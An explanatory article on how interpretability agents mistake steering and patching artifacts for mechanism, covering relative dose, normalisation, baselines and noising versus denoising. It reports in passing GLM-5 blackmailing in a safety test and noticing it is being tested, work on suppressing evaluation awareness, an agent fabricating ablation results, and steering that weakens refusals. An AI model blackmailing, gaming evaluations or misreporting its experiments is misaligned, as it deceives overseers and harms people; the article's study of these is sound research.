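# How interpretability agents mistake steering and patching artifacts for mechanism

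## What does an interpretability agent do, and when is its result an artifact?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers record the numbers that a language model computes while it reads a prompt, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer. An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses and runs these experiments on another model and interprets the results. The last step is the weak point, because an experiment can change a model's output for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works. An agent that overlooks this will report a mechanism that the model does not have.

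An imaginary agent, running a real experiment, has to explain why GLM-5, an open-weight language model, sometimes resorts to blackmail in a safety test. It picks two sentences, one in which a woman places a book on the top shelf and one in which she places it on the bottom shelf. It records the model's activations (its internal numbers) for each sentence and subtracts one set from the other. During the test, it adds a multiple of this difference to the model's activations. The model typically blackmails when pushed towards "bottom shelf". When pushed towards "top shelf", it does not, and it often remarks that this must be a test. The agent reports that the model's representation of vertical position controls its willingness to blackmail.

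Nobody should believe that report, but its measurements are real. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* attributes them to a team at the UK AI Security Institute. It is an AI-generated summary of the team's own post, so the details deserve some caution. The team was mainly interested in a different vector, built from a contrast between evaluation and deployment and meant to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The book vector was a control, and it changed the blackmail rate by about as much. If an agent had tried only the evaluation vector, its conclusion would have sounded sensible, but its evidence would have been no better than that report's. The conclusion might even have been true, since the team still thinks that experiments of this kind probably do reveal models gaming their evaluations, but the change in the blackmail rate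 could not have shown it.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, long a common choice for this research, has 12 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is 896 numbers long in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position.

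Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it reads from, and others determine what it writes. The layer's MLP, a small network of artificial neurons, works on one position at a time. Most experiments target heads and MLPs. Before either component reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size, so the proportions among its entries matter much more than its length.

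After the last layer, a final normalisation and a matrix turn the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often summarise the output as a single number, the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

Some tools only read activations, without changing them. The logit lens takes an activation h from the middle of the model and applies the last step early, p = softmax(W_U · LN(h)), where LN is the final normalisation and W_U is the output matrix. The result shows which word the model would predict if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to split activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and some features have an obvious subject.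 Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an agent to describe such features, found one that responds to nouns related to television. Reading tools can suggest hypotheses, but they cannot show that the model uses what they detect.

### Three ways to interfere

To do that, an agent needs an intervention, which is any change to the activations while the model processes a prompt. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the residual stream at some position is h = (3, 4), and one attention head contributed (1, 2) of it.

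Steering adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a coefficient α:

h' = h + αv = (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4)

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), v is usually the average activation on examples that have some property minus the average on examples that lack it. The size of the disturbance depends on the relative dose, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation it is added to. Here that is 2/5, or 0.4.

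Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the model computed on another prompt. If the head wrote (−1, 2) on the other prompt, then

h' = (3, 4) − (1, 2) + (−1, 2) = (1, 4)

The other prompt is normally a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in the property under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence identifies those that register the language. The direction of the patch also matters. Patching an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain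 the behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Setting the head's output to zero gives

h' = (3, 4) − (1, 2) = (2, 2)

and setting it to the head's average output over a dataset, say (0.5, 1), gives (2.5, 3). The value that goes in, whether zero, an average or an activation from another prompt, is the baseline, and the result can depend heavily on it. In all three cases every later layer then computes on h' as though nothing had happened.

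### From observation to report

Agents differ in their tools but follow much the same loop. They observe, propose a hypothesis, intervene, judge the result and report. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person supplies a task, 20 prompts and a list of components that take part in the task. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, then studies one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests further experiments with a reason for each. It can use the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching. It also writes its own prompts, so it can check whether a head that seems to track the recipient of a gift still does so when nobody gives anything. The run stops when the agent returns a final hypothesis without requesting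 another experiment, which took an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds.

HyVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), follows a stricter routine. It first writes a plan that specifies the prediction, the activations to intervene on, and which results would support or refute the hypothesis. Then it writes and runs the code and gives a yes-or-no verdict. HyVE uses a refuted hypothesis as context for its next attempt, and moves on to the next component once a hypothesis is supported. It bases its final labels and summary on the hypotheses it has accepted. Other agents stop at a limit on attempts or a target score. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a default limit of three refinements and a target confidence of 0.85.

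Most of the risk of mistaking an artifact for a mechanism arises when the agent judges its own result. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* points out that a programming agent can run a test suite to check its code, but research has no such check on a finding. The agent instead compares the result with its own prediction. Suppose it predicts that if a certain head carries the name "Mary", then ablating that head will lower the score for "Mary". The score falls, and the agent marks the hypothesis "supported". But any disturbance of that size at that point in the model might have lowered the score, in which case the result doesn't support the hypothesis. Writing the prediction down beforehand does not help if a rival explanation leads to the same prediction.

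### Four claims

An agent that has just watched an output change can say several things about it, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

1. Effect: the output changed when the agent intervened.
2. Specificity: this intervention changed it, and comparable interventions did not.
3. Use: the component matters when the model runs undisturbed.
4. Role: the component does the particular job that the agent names.

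A role claim is a claim that a component or direction plays a named causal part in the model's normal computation. This is what people usually want from interpretability, and it is what "mechanism claim" means in the rest of the discussion.

An effect claim needs one experiment and a measurement. A specificity claim also needs comparisons, typically with a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to a random direction or component of equal size. The shelf vector was such a comparison, and it left the evaluation vector with an effect but no demonstrated specificity. Even a successful comparison does not single out one direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, to a first approximation, adding v changes the logits by Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation.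 For a large model, many vectors w satisfy Jw = 0, and adding any of them to v leaves this change the same. In the paper's experiments, on five traits and two model families, perturbations at right angles to a steering vector also made no discernible difference to behaviour. An agent can therefore correctly report that v works and a random vector does not, yet have no grounds for calling v the direction that the model uses.

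A component can also matter to a task without playing the role its name describes. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary text examples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may well matter to the task those researchers studied, but its name looks doubtful.

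*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary for refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may claim that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not establish that the activation is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will be the same on new jailbreaks, the prompts people devise to get round refusal. The paper uses Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by whether they concern correlations, the effects of interventions, or what would have happened in a particular case. The four claims above make finer distinctions around the middle rung, because agents' experiments are interventions and their reports tend to claim more than those experiments show.

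### When the cause is the experiment

An artifact is an effect produced by the experimental procedure but reported as a result of the model's ordinary computation. In terms of the list, the agent has evidence for an effect claim but presents it as evidence for a use claim or a role claim. The experiment did take place and its measurements may be accurate, so the definition excludes fabrication. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes cases of fabrication in which an agent claimed to have run ablations that its code did not contain.

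Interventions often leave the model off-distribution, with activations unlike any it produces on ordinary input, but these activations don't always yield artifacts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless cases from "pernicious" ones. If an intervention produces the activation h + u, where u is the unnatural part, and the next matrix W gives W(h + u) = Wh, then u doesn't undermine claims about what W computes. In the pernicious cases, the unnatural part activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and that pathway happens to produce the answer the experimenter hoped for.

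A causal experiment can still mislead an agent about mechanism. When an agent only observes that an activation and an answer occur together, some earlier computation may have caused both. Setting the activation directly, with everything else held fixed, rules this out, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts steering among the most direct tests of whether a feature has causal influence. But the experiment shows only that setting the activation changed the answer. Just as a finger can move a clock's minute hand without being part of how the clock keeps time, an intervention can change a model's answer in a way that plays no part in how the model normally produces it.

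*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a toy network with three units that copies a number x to its output. Unit 1 holds x but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is zero for every input, and unit 3 also holds x. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. For x = 1 the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1; for x = 3 they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. If an agent patches the run on 1 with the run on 3, but only along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, the units become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the answer for the other input. The agent would score this as a complete success and conclude that the network uses this direction to carry x. But the patch changed the output only by making unit 2 nonzero, which never happens in normal operation.

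Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a form of patching that trains the direction to patch, commonly by rewarding it for producing the wanted answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-0.5B processed film reviews, patching one such direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state, which includes that direction. This can happen when the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way, so the larger effect isn't evidence of a cleaner mechanism. Across the models tested, training DAS to match a target instead of rewarding it for ever larger effects removed most of the excess, which therefore came from the training objective.

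It is harder to say how often ordinary models contain idle pathways that an experiment could activate. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models so that they could tell which interventions depended on them. The planted pathways were inactive on every prompt of their benchmark. When they trained DAS with the more easily detectable kinds in place, between 81% and 100% of its successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" drew more than half of their decisive margin from planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement at the final token depended on abnormal downstream activity.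 They call these candidates for the wrong mechanism, not proven cases. Their check can also miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural.

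## How can a large steering coefficient change the output without revealing a mechanism?

Steering can mislead an agent even in a model with no hidden pathways. A large enough added vector overwhelms whatever the model had computed about the prompt, and that alone changes the output. An agent that keeps raising the coefficient will therefore eventually see an effect. The strength of that effect as evidence depends a good deal on how large the vector was relative to the activation it was added to.

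### Measuring the dose

The coefficient α does not settle this by itself. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, varied it between 1 and 5, while Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, went up to 200. Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply the value of a feature by as much as 15. Nobody can rank these interventions without knowing how long the vectors and the activations were. The relative dose supplies the missing comparison:

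r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for length. If v is perpendicular to h, steering makes the activation √(1 + r²) times as long, and the cosine between the old and new activations is 1/√(1 + r²). The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Relative dose r | Cosine with the original | Angle turned | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 6° | 0.5% |
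| 0.4 | 0.928 | 22° | 8% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45° | 41% |
| 3 | 0.316 | 72° | 216% |
| 10 | 0.0995 | 84° | 905% |

A right angle is a reasonable starting assumption because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In the 896 dimensions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. Steering vectors are not random, so the cosine c between h and v may not be near zero. The cosine between the old and new activations is then (1 + rc)/√(1 + 2rc + r²). For c = 0.3 and r = 1, this is 0.81, compared with 0.71 for a right angle, which is still a large turn.

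Steering with a large coefficient can make activations much longer than the model normally produces. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the length of the last token's activation in eight models, on 5,918 question-answer pairs from the TruthfulQA benchmark. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the standard deviation ranged from 1.7% to 8.0% of the mean across layers, from the fourth layer onwards. A relative dose of 1 lengthens the activation by 41%, which is at least five standard deviations. Even a dose of about 0.4 adds one standard deviation in the layer where lengths vary most. Lengths vary more in other models. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the standard deviation reached 14.6% of the mean, so a dose of 1 would add 2.8 standard deviations. These figures come from one benchmark and one token position, so they give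 only a rough idea of the natural range.

### When the vector drowns out the prompt

In many current models, the normalisation step in front of each head and MLP is RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of entries. (A learned scaling of each entry follows, but it is the same for every prompt and does not affect the argument.) Write ĥ and v̂ for h and v shrunk to length 1. With v at right angles to h, the next component receives

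√d · (ĥ + r·v̂) / √(1 + r²)

As r grows, the ĥ term shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches √d · v̂, a fixed multiple of the steering vector. At r = 10, the prompt's contribution has a tenth of its normal strength. If two prompts have activations that point in opposite directions, (0, 5) and (0, −5), adding 50 × (1, 0) turns them into (50, 5) and (50, −5) and raises the cosine between them from −1 to 0.98. Later layers then receive nearly the same input for both prompts.

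Those layers cannot correct for this, because each reads a rescaled vector, which limits how much it can write, whereas αv stays in the residual stream and grows with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if the experimenter steers every token position, then as α becomes very large, the logits approach those the model would produce from the normalised vector v alone, and the prompt's influence on the next token vanishes. The proof concerns the limit, so it cannot be used to determine which coefficient is too large for a particular model. When they measured the models' prediction error on a million tokens of web text, it rose with the coefficient and then levelled off, as it should once the predictions stop depending on the text.

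Correcting the abnormal length of a steered activation does not necessarily prevent steering from damaging the model's other abilities. Dalili and colleagues' steering method moves the activation in ten small steps towards examples of desired answers and restores its original length, so only the direction changes. Without a further safeguard, the method raised the share of truthful answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA from 45.1% to 83.6%, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 48.7% to 0.6%. An agent that checked only the length of the steered activations would have missed this damage.

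Cao and colleagues show how quickly a model can break down as steering strength increases. They subtracted the activations of Qwen3.5-27B from those of a version fine-tuned on insecure code, and added multiples of the difference to the original model at its first 16 layers. Another model scored each answer for coherence from 0 to 100. At strength 1, all 313 answers scored above 50, compared with 63 at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. Some of the failed answers were almost empty or consisted of repeated formatting markers.

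These strengths are coefficients, not relative doses, and the true disturbance is probably larger than they suggest. A change added at one layer stays in the residual stream, and the difference measured at the next layer already includes much of it, so adding a vector at all 16 layers adds much of the same change several times. In another of their tests, however, a vector derived from secure code, added at only four layers with a coefficient of 3, left all 313 answers coherent.

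### Damage that looks like suppression

A model that steering has reduced to gibberish stops lying, but it also stops mentioning unrelated topics such as coffee. If an agent steers against a supposed "deception" direction and only counts lies, a broken model will get a perfect score. At the highest steering strength Cao and colleagues tested, the model gave hardly any coherent harmful answers, but only because it gave hardly any coherent answers. They caution against reading this as a return to safe behaviour.

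Partial damage can be harder to spot than gibberish because the output still reads well. Dalili and colleagues tested a version of their method without the part that weakens steering when an activation already points the desired way. It gave truthful answers 81.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the full method, but the share of informative answers fell from 88.2% to 52.1%. A model can avoid saying false things by saying very little, so an agent that measured only falsehoods would have reported finding a better truth direction. When the researchers reduced the step size so that the average intervention matched the full method's, informative answers recovered to 74.1%, which indicates that part of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from stronger steering.

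The usual precaution is to run a general ability test alongside the test of interest. The best-known result from this precaution is the "sweet spot" that Anthropic reported in 2024. As Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Anthropic steered a model with 29 SAE features and found that coefficients between −5 and 5 barely lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues rightly object that the score would also stay intact if the features did very little. A good score therefore rules out the general damage that the test measures, but it isn't evidence that the feature's name is correct. The measured damage also depends on the test. The experiment that reduced GSM8K accuracy to 0.6% lowered MMLU accuracy only from 61.6% to 44.4%.

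### Words that come straight from the vector

When an agent adds a "joy" vector v with coefficient α, the residual stream carries αv directly to the output matrix. If v points towards the logits of "happiness" and "laughter", those words become more likely even if the vector has no effect on the layers in between. The model could then write fluently about happiness, and the agent might mistake this for a change in the model's mood, or at least in some internal state on which its later reasoning depends.

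In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' notation, the steered logits are W · LN(h + αv + R(α)), with W and LN as in the logit lens. The term R(α) covers everything else, including how the later layers respond. A claim that the vector altered the model's reasoning is a claim about R(α), but the agent sees only the combined result. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words under the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A medical vector promoted "cardiovascular" and "clinical", and an evil vector promoted "murderous" and "terror". According to the proof described above, the vector itself should determine the words at very high strengths, so output that fits the theme perfectly is no evidence that the model has done anything with the theme.

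The way a steering vector is built can add to the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common method that appends the answer matching the behaviour to one copy of a multiple-choice question and the other answer to a second copy. Since the copies end in different tokens, the difference between their average activations will reflect those tokens as well as the behaviour. If most of the matching answers were "A", the vector would partly represent the letter A.

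Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's 2024 claims about SAE features on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available SAEs, and found a feature that tracked a token rather than a concept. An automatic labelling system had described the feature, which was near the end of the network, as "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". When they steered against it with a coefficient of −20, on a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model replaced "coffin" with "casket", a word with the same meaning. An agent that tested only prompts about drinks would have seen coffee disappear from the output and taken the label as confirmed. Similarly, steering against a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography.

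The output doesn't always show which of the two routes produced it. Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its highest recorded value and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. According to Ronge and colleagues, the answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge. The model could have given this answer because it had come to believe there was a bridge, or only because the word "bridge" had become more likely. Direct promotion is less plausible for the shelf vector in GLM-5, since a vector for "bottom shelf" has no obvious reason to favour the vocabulary of blackmail. Some other side effect has to explain that case.

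### Thresholds that look like switches

Steered behavior often appears suddenly as the coefficient increases. For example, the output may not change at coefficients of 1 and 2, but at 6 the model shows the new behavior nearly every time. A smooth change in the logits is enough to produce this pattern, but an agent may report that it has found a switch.

If an answer starts with a probability of 1%, and each unit of α adds 1 to the difference between its logit and that of the only alternative, its probability rises to 7% at α = 2, 36% at α = 4, 80% at α = 6 and 97% at α = 8. If the model always picks the most likely answer, the output flips at α ≈ 4.6 and is constant on either side. This abrupt change comes from the softmax and the choice of a single answer, and does not require anything inside the model to have two states.

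Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this S-shaped curve for a simplified language model and then looked for it in real ones. They steered models towards 12 concepts, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were roughly S-shaped. Some of the exceptions occurred at strengths where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. They also note that the number of completions containing the concept can stay flat while the probability of the relevant words rises, because those words are still too rare to appear in the samples.

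In their simplified model, steering with coefficient α multiplies the probability of each word z by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is the word's average log-probability in contexts that have the target property, minus its average in contexts that lack it. As α increases, the words with the highest M keep gaining probability. Most others rise and then fall, and words outside the target concept peak earlier than words within it.

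This may explain a result that puzzled Ronge and colleagues. They steered with a feature labelled as mentions of tennis and gave the model the opening "My favorite sport is". Without steering, the model named baseball. With a coefficient of 1 it named soccer, and it wrote about tennis only at 2. Here is the formula with invented numbers, in which M is 0 for baseball, 1 for soccer and 3 for tennis:

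| Coefficient α | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | 38% | 54% |

If the vector slightly favours soccer and strongly favours tennis, soccer stays ahead at smaller coefficients because it was more likely than tennis before steering. The model does not have to pass through a "soccer state". A simpler explanation is chance, since the researchers sampled only one completion at each setting, and a small shift in the probabilities can change a single random draw without favouring soccer at all. An agent needs the next-word probabilities to tell which explanation is right, because the generated text alone is not enough.

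Some thresholds are inside the network, and these can be artifacts too. Liu and Chen built their planted pathways from units that compute ReLU(u·x − b), which is zero unless the activation x exceeds b along the direction u. They set b slightly above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced. Half of the units used directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot, so an intervention could activate them by pushing a natural direction too far. An agent that raised the steering coefficient in such a model would see no effect from the pathway within the natural range, then a sharp effect beyond it. The agent would have found a real threshold, but one that the unsteered model never crosses on the benchmark prompts.

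### Fragile vectors and random ones

Even when the average effect is as intended, some of it can come from parts of the vector unrelated to the intended concept. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that small changes to a steering vector make little difference along most directions, but cause large, erratic swings in its effect along a few "sharp" directions, depending on the input. These sharp directions accounted for only 1–5% of the squared length of the usual difference-of-averages vector, yet steering along them alone moved behaviour the wrong way in 53–100% of cases, depending on the condition.

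The sharp part makes up 1–5% of the vector's squared length, or about 10–22% of its length. When an agent raises the coefficient, the sharp part grows with the rest of the vector, so its dose is 0.1 to 0.22 at a relative dose of 1 and 0.5 to 1.1 at a relative dose of 5. The linear approximation Jv, on which the earlier argument about interchangeable steering vectors relied, also becomes less reliable. Doubling the coefficient doubles the linear part of the effect but quadruples the part due to curvature, so two vectors that are equivalent at a low dose can have different effects at a high one.

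Ronge and colleagues found similar fragility without looking at the geometry. With a feature labelled as the effects of coffee on health, a coefficient of 5 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. At 6 and 8, the model first named a cup of hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to suffer. Some features had no visible effect until the coefficient reached 10. A feature for pigeons and airborne topics made the model name the American robin, rather than a pigeon, as an example of a bird at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, while steering in late layers tended to have little effect. The researchers picked these examples to show that failures are easy to find, so they can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Still, an agent that tries only one coefficient in one layer could see almost any of these effects and judge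 the feature by it.

Steering with random directions is the most direct test of how much an arbitrary disturbance can do, but the evidence is limited. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and others in which random vectors, as well as SAE features, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The normalisation argument suggests a possible reason. A vector at right angles to the activation, with a relative dose of 1, reduces the strength of everything else by 29%. If a model refuses when its internal evidence of harm is strong enough, this dilution might bring some requests below the threshold, whatever the vector was supposed to represent. An agent that had used a vector called "compliance" would then attribute the change to that concept, when any vector that weakened the signal could have caused it. But random directions do not always have the same effect as meaningful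 ones. The vector that Cao and colleagues derived from secure code produced no harmful answers in the setting where the insecure-code vector produced many.

### What strong steering is good for

Strong steering can still be useful for controlling a model. That requires only that the behaviour change reliably and with acceptable side effects, which is an effect claim. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists refusal, personality, factuality and expressions of uncertainty as things researchers have controlled with steering, but notes that it is unclear precisely why the method works. Side effects can also be limited. When Dalili and colleagues added a gate that weakens or disables steering on prompts unlike the examples behind the vector, LLaMA-3.1-8B still gave truthful answers 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy on mathematics and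 general knowledge stayed at or slightly above the unsteered level. This is good enough for a user who wants truthful answers and correct arithmetic, but the gate works mostly by leaving the mathematics problems unsteered, so the result does not show that steering is harmless to mathematical ability.

Steering can also provide evidence about mechanism, especially at strengths the model might reach by itself. For a vector built as a difference of averages there is a natural yardstick. Adding it once, with α = 1, moves the average activation without the property exactly onto the average activation with it. A coefficient of 5 goes five times as far, to a place where there may be no ordinary activations at all. (The yardstick holds for one layer at a time, for the reason given above.)

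Small coefficients also make it easier to tell the intended effect from general damage. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the general loss of prediction quality near α = 0 grows in proportion to α², and they found the same U-shaped curve in real models. The intended change in the logits grows in proportion to α, so halving the coefficient halves the intended change but cuts the damage to a quarter. To this approximation, the damage is also the same for α and −α, whereas a genuine effect should reverse. If a behaviour increases steadily with small positive coefficients and decreases with small negative ones, general damage is a poor explanation for it. A dose-response test is therefore more informative than one dramatic demonstration.

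The most consistent feature in Ronge and colleagues' study comes fairly close to this standard. It responded to words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. With a coefficient of 2, the model's stated favourite drink changed to coffee. With −2, the model no longer completed a sentence about a Swedish breakfast with coffee. The text remained readable both times, although the second completion was clumsy. The match between what activates the feature and how it changes the output is evidence that shouldn't be dismissed because other features fail. It would be stronger with relative doses, more than one completion per setting and a matched random control.

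A small steering coefficient makes it unlikely that the vector has overwhelmed the prompt, but it does not guarantee that the effect runs through the computation the agent has in mind. Among the successful interventions on Liu and Chen's pronoun task, those that depended on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to the model's natural activations at the point of intervention than those that did not.

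## Why does a patching result depend on the activation put in?

In patching, an agent normally takes the activation it puts in from another run of the same model. It doesn't have to choose a coefficient, as it would in steering, but it does have to choose the run. The same component can look dominant with one reasonable choice of run and minor with another, and an agent that tries only one will report the result as a fact about the component.

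### Five baselines

| Baseline | What goes in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing but zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing at all? |
| Dataset mean | The component's average output | Does it matter how this prompt differs from the average one? |
| Sampled prompt | The output on a randomly drawn prompt | Does the model need anything specific to this prompt? |
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers added to the input; one activation then restored | Which activation brings the answer back after the input is scrambled? |
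| Counterfactual prompt | The output on a matched prompt | Does the component carry the difference between the two prompts? |

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference on every prompt, plus an amount that varies by prompt. That amount is 1 on the original prompt, −1 on the counterfactual, and 0 on average over the whole dataset. The head contributes 5 in total on the original prompt.

| Baseline | Head's contribution after the swap | Fall in the score |
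|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Dataset mean | 4 | 1 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 3 | 2 |

If the whole logit difference is 6, an agent that patches in zeros will report that this head supplies five-sixths of it, while an agent that patches in the mean will report one-sixth. Both measurements are correct. Patching in the activation from a sampled prompt lowers the logit difference by 0 or 2, depending on the prompt. The example gives no figure for Gaussian noise because nobody can predict what a head will output on an input unlike any in its training data.

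If the agent claims that the head detects whatever distinguishes the two prompts, the relevant figure is 2. The constant 4 is the same on both prompts, so it carries no information about which one the model is reading. A head that added 5 to every prompt would do just as well under zero ablation without detecting any difference between them.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for a component. But the mean can also be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that writes (2, 0) on half of all prompts and (−2, 0) on the other half has a mean of (0, 0).

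They generally recommend counterfactual prompts, because these hold constant everything the two prompts share. But patching between such prompts misses components that do the same thing on both. If an agent patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country.

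### What noise does to the prompt

Current practice owes much to Heimersheim and Nanda's advice and to Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested whether conclusions held when the details of patching changed. One test case was the well-known claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers. The original evidence came from experiments that corrupted the subject of the prompt with Gaussian noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak no longer stood out. Across different numbers of restored layers, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacing the subject did.

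They do not conclude that the peak is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens gave the more concentrated result. But they did find signs that noise disrupts the model's normal working on indirect object identification (IOI), a task used in much of the evidence about patching. The model reads a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers led by Kevin Wang had earlier mapped a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that performs the task. Some of these heads, the name movers, copy a name to the output. Others, the S-inhibition heads, largely determine which name the name movers attend to.

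On ordinary prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the name movers worked as before but picked "John", which was now the right answer. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the name movers gave 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". On a scale where 1 is full recovery of the logit difference, restoring the S-inhibition heads' original outputs gave 1.04 after the name swap but only 0.49 after the noise. An agent using noise would have concluded that the S-inhibition heads account for half of the behaviour, but the noise had probably also damaged the heads that read their signal. Noise also made head 10 in layer 0 look harmful, although the earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable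 replacement exists.

The choice of which token to corrupt also matters. Most of the methods tested missed at least two of the three name movers when only the second "John" was corrupted, but almost every method found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted. An agent that had run only the first experiment might have left out the heads that write the answer.

### Two directions, two gates

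An agent that has picked a counterfactual prompt still has to decide which run to patch. Noising means patching the original run to see what breaks, and denoising means patching the counterfactual run to see what recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show how much the results can differ. In each circuit, components A and B are both on for the original prompt and off for the counterfactual, and the output is 1 when the model gets the answer right.

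| Circuit | Original run | After noising A | Counterfactual run | After denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, switching off A changes nothing because B is still on. An agent that only uses noising will call A irrelevant, and B too, although together they are the whole circuit. An agent that only uses denoising will call A sufficient, because denoising A restores the answer completely. In the AND circuit, A looks essential under noising and useless under denoising.

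Denoising can also make a late component appear to do work that earlier components did. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its saved activation already reflects what the head did. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words. An agent that wrote "this neuron is sufficient to recall the prize" would describe its experiment correctly, but in a normal run the neuron depends on the head.

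### Interactions in a real circuit

Real components are rarely pure gates, but the same difference appears in them as a number. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

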